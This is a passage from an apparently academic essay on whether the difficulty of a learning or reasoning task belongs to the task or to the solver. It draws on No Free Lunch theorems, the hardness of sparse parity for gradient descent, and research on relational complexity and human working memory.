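The most common objection is that the uniform average describes a world in which nobody could learn anything. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Nearly all functions, like nearly all long strings, have no description much shorter than a list of their values. These functions contain no pattern to learn, yet they account for almost all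 of the average.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data are very different from the uniformly random data the theorems assume. They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays into images, and gave these to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well, though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models were more likely to generate number sequences with short descriptions, even before any training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner biased towards simplicity can work in many fields.

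If they are right, the learners that people actually build may largely agree on which functions are easy, even though all possible learners do not. This would be a weaker kind of shared order of difficulty, because it would depend on what these learners have in common. The evidence for this agreement is also somewhat selective, since people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

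Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving theorems and not a belief about the world. He adds that a non-uniform world does not by itself favour any particular algorithm. Learners that predict "on" do well in a world with mostly one-switch lamps, but a world with mostly staircase lights is just as conceivable, and all learners perform equally well on average over all such worlds. On this view, an appeal to simplicity just assumes one kind of world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert gives no good reason to weight all worlds equally either.

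Wolpert is right that the objection replaces one assumption with another. But his critics can show that the uniform average is a poor guide to the tasks solvers face without proving that the world is simple.

A preference for simplicity also helps less than one might expect. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some learner beats chance if simple functions are more probable, but they call the result extremely weak. In their example, each of the 16 four-digit binary strings is labelled with its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. The learner fails because of the examples it received, even though the function is simple.

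### Where the first bias comes from

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learners cannot get all of their bias from experience. In their example, a learner knows that an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 becomes 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the remainder taken after division by 19, also fits, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three known values, and equally many of them give each possible answer for 0.

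If each creature in a population computes one of these functions and dies when it gets the day's number wrong, those that survive three days all agree on 4, 8 and 11. But if all functions were equally common at the start, only one in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can strengthen a bias only if the original population already has one. The same counting argument applies to a learner that uses earlier problems to learn which functions to expect.

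Ebtekar and colleagues propose that a learner should prefer functions that have short programs given all the information it already has, which they call its information vantage point. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains extra information about the data, but the proof concerns an ideal learner with unlimited computing time. The proposal also makes simplicity relative to the solver, since the same function may take a few symbols for a solver with the right software library and thousands for one without it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that the choice of language in which to measure simplicity is itself part of the inductive bias. Description length therefore does not make learning difficulty independent of the solver.

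Part of the difficulty does belong to the task. In a textbook version of the theorem, every learner fails in some situation unless the number of examples it sees is comparable to the number of possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that far fewer examples can be enough when some inputs are much more common than others. The number needed depends on the Rényi entropy of the inputs, which measures how evenly they are spread. If only a thousand of a million possible inputs occur, all equally often, the effective number of inputs is a thousand. This effective number is the same for every learner, whatever its bias.

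### When rearrangements are not equally likely

The search theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. In 2001 Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that, if all functions in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's values among the points always gives another function in the set.

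For example, suppose exactly one of three boxes contains a coin. The set of possible arrangements is closed under permutation if the coin may be in any box, but not if it is never in the third. In the second case, a searcher that opens the first two boxes first needs 1.5 openings on average, while one that starts with the third needs 2.5. Similarly, hill climbing can work in a real landscape because neighbouring points usually have similar heights, a pattern that a random shuffle would destroy.

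Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, found that searchers benefit only a little when simple functions are more probable. The average number of tests needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points, though the proportion may be tiny. This is because some simple functions are hard to search. For example, a function that is 1 at one of a million points and 0 everywhere else takes only about 20 bits to describe, apart from a fixed overhead. If the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, every searcher needs about 500,000 tests on average to find it.

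### Guarantees relative to a class of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection is that many standard algorithms do not go from data alone to a conclusion. They also need a model, such as a list of candidate rules, which the user supplies. One such algorithm chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error on new cases exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

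√(ln(number of rules) / (2 × number of examples)).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. An algorithm that chooses the rule with the most errors is instead guaranteed to do almost as badly as the worst rule on the list. So some learning methods are better than others, relative to the same list.

Wolpert replies that such guarantees usually count errors on all inputs, including those in the training data, and that they don't yield a preference about unseen inputs without an assumption about which functions are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that counting errors on all inputs often hardly differs from counting them only on unseen inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features, all inputs equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the expected difference is less than about one in a million. They instead reconcile the results by pointing out that if all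 functions are equally likely, the best and worst rules on the list are both wrong about half the time, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

A defender of intrinsic difficulty can make the list of possible rules part of the task. Suppose a teacher announces that the rule is to multiply the input by some number, add another, and take the remainder after division by 19. There are 361 such rules. One example narrows them to 19, which all give different answers for every other input, and a second example leaves one. Every learner that must be right for all 361 rules therefore needs two examples, however it works. If the rule may also include the square and cube of the input, the minimum is four.

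These are shared lower bounds, but they depend on the announcement. Without it, a learner that assumes "the output equals the input" as soon as it sees 4 turn into 4 may be correct after a single example. Whether the minimum is a property of the task or of the learner depends on who supplied the list.

### Problems that leave nothing to infer

The theorems are about inference from incomplete data and do not extend to computing the answer to a fully specified problem. A 3-SAT formula, for example, determines its own answer. A program that tries every assignment is therefore right on every formula, while one that always gives the opposite answer is wrong on every formula, so the two differ in accuracy under any average over formulas.

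Wolpert and Macready treat computational complexity as a separate, complementary subject. But they add that a fully specified function can be "effectively unknown", since a person with a map of the cities still does not know the shortest round trip. Their theorem can then apply to an algorithm that only proposes complete routes and looks up their lengths. It does not apply to branch and bound, which uses the lengths of partial routes to rule out many complete ones at once. A solver can therefore escape the limit by using the problem's structure.

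Whether a solver needs inductive bias can depend on what they already know about the game. Someone who knows the rules of Number Scrabble can work out the eight winning sets without any inductive bias. But if they have only seen a few finished games and have to guess what makes a set of digits win, many rules will fit those games equally well, and they need some bias to choose among them.

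## Functions that are easy to compute and hard to learn

A learner can have a suitable inductive bias and plenty of examples and still fail, because finding the rule that fits them takes too much computation. Learning a function and then computing it requires at least three things: enough examples to identify the rule, enough computation to find the rule from those examples, and enough computation to apply it. Neural networks usually find rules by gradient descent, which can be extremely slow even when the function is easy to compute and a few dozen examples are enough to identify it.

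### Sparse parity

Suppose a panel has n switches, and k of them are secretly connected to a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. The learner sees random settings of all the switches, along with whether the lamp is on for each, and has to predict whether the lamp is on for new settings. Researchers call this function sparse parity. A staircase light with two switches is the case where n and k are both 2.

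Computing the function takes k − 1 gates, each of which reports whether its two inputs differ. Ten connected switches need only nine gates.

With 100 switches, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten. To identify the right set, whichever it is, a learner needs at least 44 examples, since 43 on-or-off labels can distinguish only 8.8 × 10¹² sets. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 60 examples almost always leave only the right one. In general, about k log n examples are enough to identify a set of k switches among n, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

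A computer that tests a billion sets per second would need about five hours to try them all. With 20 connected switches it would need about 17,000 years. Gaussian elimination, the method that solves random XORSAT, is much faster. Let s₁ be 1 if switch 1 is connected and 0 if not, and so on. Each example then gives an equation, as in this case with four switches:

| Switches that are up | Lamp | Equation |
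|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | on | s₁ + s₂ is odd |
| 2 and 4 | off | s₂ + s₄ is even |
| 1 and 3 | off | s₁ + s₃ is even |
| 2, 3 and 4 | on | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ is odd |

Adding the equations for "2 and 4" and "2, 3 and 4" cancels s₂ and s₄ and shows that s₃ is odd, so switch 3 is connected. The equation for "1 and 3" then implies that switch 1 is connected too. The remaining equations rule out switches 2 and 4. For 100 switches, the method needs slightly more than 100 examples and about a million steps, however many switches are connected.

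### Why the gradient is nearly uninformative

A neural network's output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The gradient measures how the average error would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at a time.

A partly correct answer to a parity problem predicts no better than a coin toss. A learner that has found nine of the ten connected switches predicts the lamp wrongly whenever the tenth is up, which is half the time. The password that did not confirm individual bits was hard to guess for the same reason.

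*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) restates a theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that limits how much the gradient can depend on the hidden set. If the possible target functions are uncorrelated, as different parities are, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most F² divided by the number of targets, where F limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets, the part of the gradient that depends on the right set is typically no larger than about one four-millionth of F. The random error in an average over m examples shrinks as 1/√m, so detecting this part would take roughly 10¹³ examples.

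Michael Kearns's statistical-query model extends the argument to many other learners. A learner in this model never sees individual examples, but it can request the average of any bounded function of an example and receive an answer that is correct to within some tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why such a learner needs many queries to learn parity. Because parities are uncorrelated, a query can have a correlation above τ with at most about 1/τ² of them, or 10,000 when τ is 0.01. For all the other parities, the learner may get the same answer. It therefore needs about 1.7 billion queries to cover all the possibilities, whatever its architecture and however much it computes between queries.

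Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this case with 100 bits and a random set of ten. A network with 75 million weights, trained with SGD on 100,000 examples, fitted 99.8% of them but was right on only 50.7% of new ones. They also showed examples to the language model GPT-5-Thinking, asked it for up to five short programs that might explain them, and kept the program that did best on other examples. With 200 examples in all and tools for running code, this procedure found a rule that was right on every test case, but without the tools it did no better than chance. Gaussian elimination is a textbook method that fits in a short program, so a model that can run code may have little trouble with a function that its own training method could hardly learn.

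### Progress behind a flat error curve

Gradient descent can learn parities that depend on only a few bits. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of n bits, of which k determined the parity, with n up to 30 and k up to four. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This growth is close to the statistical-query limit.

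In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. During the flat period, the weights that mattered were growing steadily. Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was not a random search that eventually got lucky. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that began with the same weights also took similar times, even when they received different examples.

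A single artificial neuron shows where this progress comes from. Each bit is coded as +1 or −1, and the neuron outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. For 31 bits, four of which matter, the calculated gradient is about 0.0025 for the weight of each relevant bit and 0.0003 for each of the others. The relevant bits can therefore be identified from the gradient at the start, but telling the two values apart requires averaging over more than a million examples. For 101 bits, ten of which matter, the larger value is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the average would need more than 10¹⁴ examples.

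Accuracy is a poor measure of how close a network is to learning a parity, because a network that has nearly found the bits the parity depends on can score the same as one that has just started training.

### Staircases and leaps

If "up" is −1 and "down" is +1, a parity is a product of the connected switches' values. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four relevant variables hidden among d:

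- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The sum takes more operations to compute than the product, but SGD learns it much faster. The term z₁ correlates with the answer by itself, so the network soon finds that variable. It then has to find only one more variable to learn z₁z₂, and each later term in this "staircase" adds one more. For the product alone, the network has to find all four variables together. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the sum takes about d steps to learn and the product about d³, where d is the number of variables, so with 100 variables the sum takes about 100 steps and the product about a million.

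The leap of a function measures this difference. It is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the terms add one, two and four new variables, so the leap is 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from rare exceptions, SGD on ordinary networks needs about d^(L−1) steps for a function of leap L, and about d steps if L is 1. They proved a version of this for certain functions and a modified form of SGD.

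In another experiment, a network was trained on a function of 100 variables, only 14 of which were relevant. The function's terms added one, four, four and five new relevant variables in turn. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before each new group. The conjecture predicts about 10⁸ training steps for this function and 10²⁶ for one consisting only of the product of all 14 variables.

For continuous, normally distributed inputs, the corresponding measure is the information exponent, which is the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with the target. Suppose the target is t³ − 3t, where t is the input's position along one hidden direction in d dimensions. It is uncorrelated with every straight line and parabola in t, so its information exponent is 3. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that, in the setting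 they study, standard SGD needs at least about d^(k−1) examples for a bounded target with information exponent k above 1.

However, small changes to the training method can avoid these limits. The square of t³ − 3t does correlate with t², so squaring the answers before training reduces the exponent from 3 to 2. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes a similar transformation that reduces the leap of certain polynomials to at most 2. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) reports that using each batch of examples twice also overcomes the limit for many functions. For these methods, *The Generative Leap* (2025) replaces the information exponent with a "generative exponent", which accounts for such transformations.

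Transforming the answers does not help with parity. Its answers take only two values, so any transformation just shifts and rescales them.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

A teacher can turn a parity into a staircase by supplying intermediate answers. In 2023 Noam Wies and colleagues proved that recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time, can learn parity efficiently this way. Kim and Suzuki extended the result to a simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They split a parity of k bits into a tree of k − 1 smaller parities, each combining two values that are either input bits or the results of earlier steps.

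If 32 of 64 bits matter, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of relevant bits. The tree has 31 steps, each a choice among at most 4,371 pairs. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single gradient update is enough to learn the function if training includes the right answer to every step, supplies the correct results of earlier steps, and uses somewhat more than d² examples for d input bits.

Their experiments with 100,000 examples were consistent with this. A network trained only on the final answers learned nothing, and its output settled midway between the two possible answers. A network given the correct intermediate results during training solved the task. When a network had to build on its own intermediate results, errors accumulated and it never predicted the final answer, but it succeeded when a filter blocked each level of the tree until the level below was producing useful results.

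The function is the same in all these experiments, so how hard it is to learn does not depend on the function alone. But with supervision, each example carries 31 labels instead of one, and only a teacher who already knows the relevant bits can provide them. If the training data are part of the task, the network trained with supervision learned an easier task.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) examines whether room to write out steps is enough for a transformer to learn such functions. It defines a function's globality degree as roughly the number of input symbols that a learner must consider together, in addition to the overall symbol counts, to gain any information about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch do not efficiently learn functions with a high globality degree. A scratchpad for intermediate text does not remove this barrier if training does not specify what to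 write in it. Supervising the steps can remove the barrier, but the network may then do badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. To address this, the paper proposes an "inductive scratchpad", in which the network learns to get from one state of the work to the next and then repeats that step.

### Hard to compute and easy to learn

Some functions are also hard to compute but easy to learn, because a task can be hard in the worst case while a learner only has to be right on most of the instances it meets.

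Suppose a learner has to predict whether random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables have a solution, and the number of clauses varies evenly between 200 and 700. Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, the learner can judge by the number of clauses alone, like a person in the light-bulb experiment who judges only by the number of bulbs. If it answers "yes" below about 430 clauses and "no" above, it will be right more than 90% of the time, and it could find that cut-off from a modest number of examples. It would fail on formulas near the threshold and on any designed to mislead it.

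Training a network is another example. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of examples. Yet gradient descent routinely fits much larger networks to data, partly because many more settings of their weights work. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, fitting the 100,000 examples was the part that succeeded.

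### Lower bounds for a class of solvers

The statistical-query bound suggests a middle position between intrinsic and solver-relative difficulty. It limits every learner that gets information only through approximate averages, regardless of the learner's network or skill. One could therefore say that sparse parity is intrinsically hard for such learners. However, the bound applies to the family of all possible sets rather than to any single set, because a learner with the right set built in needs no queries.

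It is less clear which real solvers belong to the class. The statistical-query model allows any errors within the tolerance, including the least helpful ones, whereas the errors in SGD come from random sampling. Barzilai and Shamir show how much this difference can matter, using a target that copies one of d input bits. SGD on a suitable network identifies the bit in about log d steps, but a version of the statistical-query bound predicts a number of steps that grows as a power of d.

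The precision of the answers matters too. If each answer is an average over a batch of ten examples and is accurate to better than one part in 20, the learner can work out exactly how many of the ten have any given property and use such counts to reconstruct individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that a learner with such precise answers can imitate any algorithm that works directly on examples, including Gaussian elimination. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed an artificial network on which ordinary SGD learns parities in this way.

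Barzilai and Shamir therefore proved some limits directly for ordinary SGD. One of their targets is a rapidly oscillating wave along a hidden direction, a continuous relative of parity. When the dimension d is large enough, two-layer networks of any practical width make almost no progress on it for e^(d^(1/3)) steps, even if their neurons compute waves of the same form. For a million dimensions, that is about 10⁴³ steps. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses the statistical-query bound to derive a different kind of limit, a minimum effective width for the network. Below that width, the gradients are zero for every possible target, so the kind of learner the paper considers cannot make progress towards the right one.

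How hard a parity is to learn also varies among gradient-trained solvers. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) reports a test on parities of two bits out of ten. Simple feedforward networks trained on the examples were nearly always right. Transformers that had to learn from the same number of examples in their input made no progress, even though there are only 45 possible pairs of bits.

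A function that is easier than another for statistical-query learners can be harder for other solvers. Suppose nine of 100 switches are connected, and the lamp is on when at least five of the nine are up. Each connected switch matches the lamp about 64% of the time and each of the others 50%, so a statistical-query learner can find the connected ones with 100 rough queries, which makes this function far easier for it than parity. A solver that uses only Gaussian elimination can learn the parity but not this function, because its equations will soon contradict each other.

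Errors in the labels make parity harder for Gaussian elimination as well. If one label in ten is wrong, a set of 100 examples is free of errors only about once in 38,000 tries. A computer can still try that many sets and check each result against more examples, but for 1,000 switches the chance of an error-free set falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns noisy sparse parity in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Cryptographers have based several schemes on the conjecture that none exists. If they are right, learning noisy parity takes a minimum time for every algorithm on an ordinary computer that starts without information about the connected switches, whether or not it uses gradients. But the main evidence for the conjecture is that nobody has found a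 faster method, which was also the main evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026.

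## Difficulty as load on human working memory

Parity is hard for gradient descent because the connected switches are informative only when considered together. People have a similar problem with facts that make sense only in combination. Their working memory, which holds the information they are using, is very small. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit of its central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. If a task is hard because it exceeds this limit, its difficulty may come from human memory as much as from the task.

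### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that a task's difficulty depends on how many variables a person has to relate in a single mental step. A task's relational complexity is the number of variables related in its most demanding step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but its relational complexity is low because each step relates only a few variables.

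| Relation | Variables | Example | Typical age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary | 1 | Fido is a dog | 1 year |
| Binary | 2 | a horse is bigger than a mouse | 2 years |
| Ternary | 3 | two numbers and their sum | 5 years |
| Quaternary | 4 | a/b = c/d | 11 years |

The ages are roughly when children begin to handle each kind of relation. Halford and colleagues put the adult limit at about one quaternary relation, though performance declines gradually around that point.

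A set of facts can mention three things without requiring anyone to relate three variables at once. Halford and colleagues give this example:

- John played tennis at the school.
- John played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the park.

In one example, three facts record who played which game and where. They can be split into two lists, one pairing players with games and the other pairing games with places. Joining the lists recovers exactly the three facts, so the relation is really binary. This changes if we add a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school. John played soccer somewhere else, but the lists now pair John with soccer and soccer with the school, so joining them wrongly puts his game at the school. The other ways of splitting the facts fail too, so this relation is ternary. Because the test depends only on the facts, relational complexity looks like an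 intrinsic measure.

### Transitive inference

If Tom is smarter than John, and John is smarter than Stan, then Tom is smarter than Stan. Each premise relates two people, and neither settles the order alone. The first premise places John second or third, and the second places him first or second, so both are needed to place him second. Combining them is therefore a ternary step, because it relates all three people at once, while reading off the conclusion afterwards is binary, because it relates only Tom and Stan.

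In 1986 Murray Maybery, John Bain and Halford tested whether combining the premises is the demanding step. Adults read the premises one at a time and had to say "beep" whenever they heard a tone, so a slow response indicated that the reasoning was taking up capacity. Responses were slowest during the second premise, when people had to combine it with the first. This did not happen with unconnected premises such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "Peter is smarter than Stan". Combining the premises also added more load than negative wording, such as "John is not as tall as Tom", which earlier theories had used to explain the difficulty.

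James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak report clearer evidence in a commentary published with the 1998 article. They asked people to arrange name cards by height, using statements about who was taller than whom. When the statements came in order (Bob is taller than Fred, Fred is taller than Sam), each new name could go at the end of the row. When the statements were scrambled, people had to consider two of them together. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, got more than 80% right on the ordered problems, even with five names, but did no better than chance on the scrambled ones. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere stayed above 80% on both. The ordered and scrambled problems had the same numbers of names and statements, so the amount of information can't explain the difference.

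### Segmentation and chunking

People understand many concepts that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues explain this by two ways of reducing the load.

Segmentation splits a task into smaller steps that a person does one after another. For example, whether a balance scale tips depends on a weight and a distance on each side, which makes four variables. With 3 kilograms at the fourth notch on the left and 2 kilograms at the fifth on the right, a person can multiply 3 by 4, then 2 by 5, and then compare 12 with 10. No step relates more than three variables. But a person who devises this method, rather than learning it from a teacher, has to understand how all four variables together determine the result.

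Chunking recodes several variables as one. Velocity is distance divided by time, so a person has to relate three variables to see that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the velocity. A speedometer shows velocity as a single number, such as 60 km/h. The person can then define acceleration as the change in velocity divided by time, treat acceleration as a single number too, and multiply it by mass to get force. However, a person can't reason about the parts of a chunk while treating it as one variable. Someone who thinks of velocity as a speedometer reading has to separate it into distance and time again to work out how it changes with distance.

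An analyst cannot score a task's load on working memory without knowing how people do the task. John Sweller points out in his commentary that a problem about distance, speed and time involves more than three variables for a novice, who still has to work out what the terms mean, and fewer for an expert, who recognises the problem as a familiar type. Halford and colleagues agree, and say that an analyst should first find out by experiment what steps people take.

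The complexity of a single problem can even depend on the problems around it. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, their reply to the commentaries, Halford and colleagues compare two sets of equations:

- x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8, x + 3 = 8
- x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5, x + 1 = 6

Every equation has five symbols, but three things vary in the top set (x and both numbers). In the bottom set the number added is always 1, so a person can subtract 1 each time without treating that number as a variable. The equation x + 1 = 7 is therefore binary in the bottom set but would be ternary in a mixed set. Hernández-Orallo found the same problem with search effort, where an instance had a difficulty only relative to a task.

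### Testing the limit of four

Halford and colleagues first estimated the adult limit by asking 30 academics and graduate students to name the most complex statistical interaction they could confidently interpret. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the others. Suppose hot weather raises ice-cream sales, the rise is larger at weekends, and this weekend difference is larger in cities than in villages. This is a three-way interaction between temperature, day and place, and nobody can describe it correctly by considering the variables one at a time.

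*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and Bain, replaced this self-assessment with a test. Thirty academics completed written descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs, according to the University of Queensland (2005). They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and performed at chance level on a five-way interaction. Their confidence also fell as the interactions became more complex.

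The sharp decline is good evidence of a limit, but the exact number depends partly on which variables are counted. The 2005 study counts only the variables that affect the outcome and concludes that people can handle at most four. The 1998 article also counts the outcome, such as ice-cream sales, so a four-way interaction relates five variables.

Studies of the Tower of London puzzle tested the theory on planning. The solver moves coloured pieces between pegs, one at a time, to match a target arrangement. In 2014 Glenda Andrews, Halford and colleagues gave a four-disc version to stroke patients and healthy people. Problems with higher relational complexity were harder. Patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people at every level of complexity, while other patients did worse only on quaternary problems. But the more complex problems also tended to need more moves and a deeper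 search, so the results do not isolate the effect of relating more variables.

Evidence from children suggests that the measure applies across different kinds of task. Andrews tested children aged four to eight on six kinds of task, including transitive inference, sentence comprehension and sorting things into classes and subclasses. A single statistical factor underlay performance on all six, and children's scores on it correlated 0.80 with age. In another experiment, children used pairs of coloured blocks to work out the order of blocks B and D, then had to place C, which belonged between them. Among children who had ordered B and D correctly, 42% of placements of C were correct at age four and 95% at age six.

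### Capacity or knowledge?

Several commentators doubted that growing capacity explains the differences between ages, because older children also know more. Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann describe a game in which an experimenter hides a sticker under one of three objects of decreasing size. The child has to look under the corresponding object in another set, where the object of the same size is the wrong choice. Three-year-olds were right 43% of the time and five-year-olds 82%. But three-year-olds who learned to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby" reached 84% within a single session. Some of the benefit remained four to eight weeks later, when these children scored 62% and an untrained group scored 28%.

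In their reply, Halford and colleagues suggest that children can solve such tasks without relating all three objects. A child might distinguish only "the smallest" from "the other two". This always works for the smallest object and half the time for the others, for an average of about 67%. That could explain a moderate score, but the children who used the labels scored well above 67%. Halford and colleagues also argue that knowledge and capacity interact, so the effect observed in a study depends on what its design allows. They report that training on their own tasks helped only children who were old enough to have sufficient capacity.

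Usha Goswami's commentary raises the deeper problem that nobody has an independent test of whether a child is relating three variables. Without one, researchers can treat failure as evidence of a limit and still attribute any success to a simpler strategy. In her own disputed experiment, for example, children had to match the smallest, middle or largest of three cups to its counterpart in another set. In the hardest condition, three-year-olds were right 70% of the time and four-year-olds 86%. Halford and colleagues calculated that a child who just chose the cup closest in actual size would get 78%. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the children used this strategy.

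Predictions made in advance are better evidence than explanations made afterward. In 1993 Halford predicted that two- and three-year-olds could judge a balance scale by weight alone or by distance alone, but could not combine the two. His reason was that each comparison on its own is binary. Robert Siegler had found no sign of either ability before about age five. Halford and a colleague confirmed the prediction in 1995.

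### Equivalent versions of the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs there are 27 possible arrangements. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared the puzzle with stories in which each arrangement and each legal move had an exact counterpart.

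In some versions, three monsters of different sizes held three globes of different sizes. People had to reach a target arrangement by passing globes between monsters or by making the globes shrink and grow, depending on the version. Passing a globe corresponds to moving a disc. In the version where globes change size, each monster corresponds to a disc, and the size of its globe corresponds to a peg. The rules of this version are also harder to apply. For example, a monster's globe may not change to the size of a larger monster's globe.

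The hardest version took about half an hour, 16 times as long as the easiest, which took about two minutes. Versions in which globes changed size took roughly twice as long as those in which they changed hands. All the versions had the same number of arrangements and the same connections between them, so neither can explain the difference.

Kotovsky and his colleagues traced the difference in difficulty between versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to memory load. People first explored without much progress, then reached the solution in a short final run. This run began once they could plan two moves ahead, which they could do only after the rules had become automatic and no longer took up working memory. The physical puzzle, with pegs and discs, reduces the load because the solver can see at once which disc is on top and whether it is smaller than another. A person who imagines a globe changing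 size has to remember and check more.

Sweller argues that these results are a problem for relational complexity, because puzzles with the same structure should have the same complexity. Halford and colleagues reply that their complexity can differ, because people may solve them through different steps. They compare two problems. First, if the day five days after the day before yesterday is a Friday, what day is tomorrow? Second, if a number minus 2 plus 5 is 6, what is one more than that number? With Sunday as day 1, the answer to both is 4, which stands for Wednesday in the first problem. The arithmetic problem splits into familiar steps that each relate at most three variables. The weekday problem is harder because most people have no ready method for it, and to plan one they have to grasp the structure of the whole problem.

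This reply is consistent with the theory but weakens its predictions. On the Tower of Hanoi, moving disc 3 to peg C requires first moving disc 2 to peg B, which requires first moving disc 1 to peg C. That plan has six variables (three discs and three pegs), more than people can manage according to the theory. Halford and colleagues explain that people treat the two smaller discs as one, which leaves four variables. Juan Pascual-Leone objects that the theory has no explicit rules for when people chunk or segment, so an analyst can use either to explain away an awkward result. Halford and colleagues answer that people cannot split variables that interact, and that researchers must establish the steps with separate evidence. Such evidence makes the theory testable, but the structure of the puzzle alone would not have predicted the 16-fold difference.

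### The length of a rule

A different approach to human difficulty leaves memory out and measures the rule that people have to learn. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories of eight objects, each of which was, for example, black or white, triangular or square, and large or small. Four objects belonged to the category and four did not. People guessed whether each object belonged, learned the answer, and continued until they made no mistakes. Apart from swaps of features or values, there are only six types of such category:

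| Type | An object belongs if it is | Features in the shortest rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | black | 1 |
| II | black and triangular, or white and square | 4 |
| III | large and black, or small and triangular | 4 |
| IV | black and triangular, or large and either black or triangular | 5 |
| V | black but not both large and triangular, or white, large and triangular | 6 |
| VI | any object with an odd number of the features black, triangular and large | 10 |

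The last column counts every mention of a feature in a rule written with only "and", "or" and "not". People found type I easiest, then type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equal, and type VI was the hardest.

In 2000 Jacob Feldman proposed that the length of this shortest rule, which he called Boolean complexity, determines how hard a concept is to learn. He tested 76 concepts with three or four features. Rule length and whether the category contained the minority or the majority of the objects together explained about half of the variation in people's performance. This is a notable success for description length as a measure of difficulty, because neither predictor uses an estimate of memory capacity or a record of how anyone solved the problems.

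Rule length fits the human order less closely than it first appeared. Feldman gave types III, IV and V a length of 6 each, which matched the human order exactly. But Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that III and IV have the shorter rules shown in the table. Types II and III therefore tie, even though people found II easier. Relational complexity explains this difference, because type II relates two features to category membership and type III relates three. However, it gives types III to VI the same score of four variables, so unlike rule length, it does not explain why type VI is the hardest.

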